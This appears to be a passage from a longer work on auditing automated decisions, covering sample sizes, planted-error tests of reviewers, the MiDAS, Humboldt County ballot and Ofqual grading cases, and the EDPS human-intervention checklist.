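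Whether an audit finds an error depends on which records the auditor checks. An auditor checking MiDAS against quarterly wages would have divided them by the number of weeks, as the software did, and reached the same result. Weekly payroll records or a telephone call to the employer could have shown that the result was wrong.

A small audit is enough to find common errors. If a supervisor in Michigan had drawn 20 of the computer-only findings at random and investigated them properly, about 17 would have turned out to be wrong, judging by the later reversal rate of 85%. The audit might have taken a week or two in the autumn of 2013. Rarer errors require larger samples. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 20 would have only an 18% chance of containing an error, and by the rule of three it takes about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of including one.

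An organisation can measure *h*, the share of errors its reviewers catch, by planting cases with a known mistake in their ordinary work. Suppose the driver platform plants 50 wrong blocks and its analysts cancel 20, so *h* is 40%. Suppose also that an audit has shown that 10% of real blocks are wrong, and that the analysts cancelled 45 of the last 1,000. About 100 of those 1,000 blocks were wrong, and the analysts should have cancelled about 40 of them. The other five cancellations were among the 900 correct blocks, so *f*, the share of correct blocks cancelled, is about 0.6%.

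This result is imprecise because the platform planted only 50 errors. The true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 28% to 54%. At the lower end, analysts would have fixed 28 errors and wrongly changed 17 correct blocks, for an *f* of 1.9%. At the upper end, *f* could be zero. The platform could narrow this range by planting more errors, or measure *f* directly by planting blocks it knows are correct.

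The planted mistakes also have to resemble real ones. In the experiment with the coding agent, people caught some hidden defects far more often than others, so a manager could raise or lower the catch rate considerably by choosing which errors to plant. Mistakes found in earlier audits are a sensible starting point, though they leave out the kinds that nobody has found yet. Reviewers will probably look harder if they know a test is under way, so the planted cases need to arrive at unpredictable times.

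### The missing ballots in Humboldt County

Some errors are concentrated in so few cases that a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Humboldt County, California, found such an error in 2008 because volunteers had counted every ballot a second time.

Carolyn Crnich, who ran elections in Humboldt County, certified the November election results on the morning of 1 December. That afternoon Mitch Trachtenberg, a volunteer, told her the count was wrong. According to Zinner, volunteers from the Humboldt County Election Transparency Project had spent 65 hours scanning all 60,000 or so paper ballots on an ordinary commercial scanner and counting the images with their own software. They found 216 more ballots than the county had counted. Trachtenberg traced 197 of them to a batch of postal votes from a single precinct in Eureka.

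The county's software had counted those 197 ballots on election night and still included them in a report printed three weeks later, but then deleted them. The program could erase the first batch loaded into it when an operator removed any later batch. The manufacturer, Premier Election Solutions, had known about the flaw since 2004 and had given some counties a workaround. The program's audit log kept no trace of the missing batch, so an inspector who read the whole log would have found nothing wrong.

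California did require an audit, in which officials counted the ballots from 1% of precincts by hand. But the audit covered only votes cast at polling places, and the missing votes had come by post. A 1% sample works well for finding an error spread across the county, but even if it had included postal votes, it would have had only about a 1% chance of selecting the one affected precinct.

The volunteers succeeded because they had a separate record. The county's software had no control over the paper ballots, and the second scanner and counting program did not share its flaw. A much simpler check might also have worked. Comparing the number of postal ballots received in each precinct with the number in the final count would have left 197 unaccounted for.

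Crnich told the Times-Standard that the lost votes would not have changed the outcome of any race (Greenson, 2008, *Software glitch yields inaccurate election results*). That is partly why the error could have gone unnoticed. If a missing batch had reversed an expected result, the loser might have demanded a recount, but nobody had a reason to question results that looked plausible. California later withdrew its approval of the version of the software that Humboldt used.

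### What the EDPS checklist covers

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) turned much of this into a list of controls for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It is a self-assessment tool, and the EDPS notes that it is not a formal test of legal compliance.

The EDPS wants organisations to set targets for oversight, such as error detection rate and override frequency, and to report the results to management regularly. They should record and analyse every override, measure how quickly operators react, and test how operators decide without the system's help. More than one person should independently check decisions with legal or other serious effects, and the organisation should document how often these reviewers disagree. People affected by decisions should have an easy-to-use appeal process.

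To find hidden errors, the EDPS recommends regular internal audits of decision logs, independent outside audits, and tests that plant anomalies and record how accurately and quickly operators respond. It suggests auditing a fixed share of the logs, for example 10%, and including different kinds of outcome, such as approvals and refusals. An audit that covered only blocked drivers would never find a cheating driver the software had missed.

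A percentage is not a very good way to set the size of a sample, however. If a system makes 200 decisions a year, 10% is 20 cases, too few to detect anything but gross failure, and if it makes ten million, 10% is a million, more than almost anyone could check carefully. The number of cases checked matters instead, because 300 cases without an error put the same upper bound of about 1% on the error rate whether they came from 3,000 decisions or three million.

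Sampling logs also has the weakness that Humboldt exposed. A log contains only what the system recorded, so auditors need to compare it with something outside the system. No sample of logs can show whether the applicants a lender refused would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem. The EDPS leaves this problem unsolved because it does not suggest approving a few of these applicants at random, though that omission is understandable in a general checklist.

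Frequent human correction is itself a warning sign. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advises against deploying a system that regularly needs human intervention to work properly or avoid harm.

### What checking cannot settle

At an hour per file, auditing 300 cases takes one person eight weeks, which most public agencies could spare. Looking for an error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions would mean checking about 30,000 files, which would take the same person more than 15 years. Random audits therefore work well for finding a rule like the one in MiDAS but are impractical for finding a rare fault, even one that kills someone. An agency could concentrate on the decisions that would do the most harm if they were wrong, but it would then learn less about the others.

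Errors planted to test staff can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. If an analyst misses a planted block on a real driver, the driver loses a night's income. The platform can invent drivers for the tests or have the software cancel planted blocks before they take effect, though analysts may learn to recognise the fakes. In a control room, a planted alarm could distract an operator from a real one. The EDPS therefore limits these tests to occasions when they will not affect the public or make operators perform worse.

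The hardest decisions to audit are those with no agreed right answer. In the summer of 2020, the pandemic prevented England's schools from holding A-level exams, which largely decide university places. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to calculate grades instead. Zinner writes that nearly 40% of these grades were lower than the schools' own assessments. Four days after students received their results, the government and Ofqual abandoned this approach and gave each student the higher of the school's grade and the calculated one.

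No source record could settle which grade a student deserved, because the student had never sat the exam. An auditor who treated the schools' assessments as correct would have found a very high error rate, but Ofqual later found that schools had been generous, more so in some subjects than others. An auditor could still have checked whether the software followed its published method and which students it marked down most. The largest effects fell on big groups of students at state schools, and anyone with the data could see this pattern without knowing any student's true grade.

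For less extreme cases, an organisation can give the same files to two auditors who work separately. If they disagree about 20% of the files, a measured error rate of 10% may only reflect which auditor got which file. The figure is then too unreliable to use in deciding whether the software or its reviewers are at fault.
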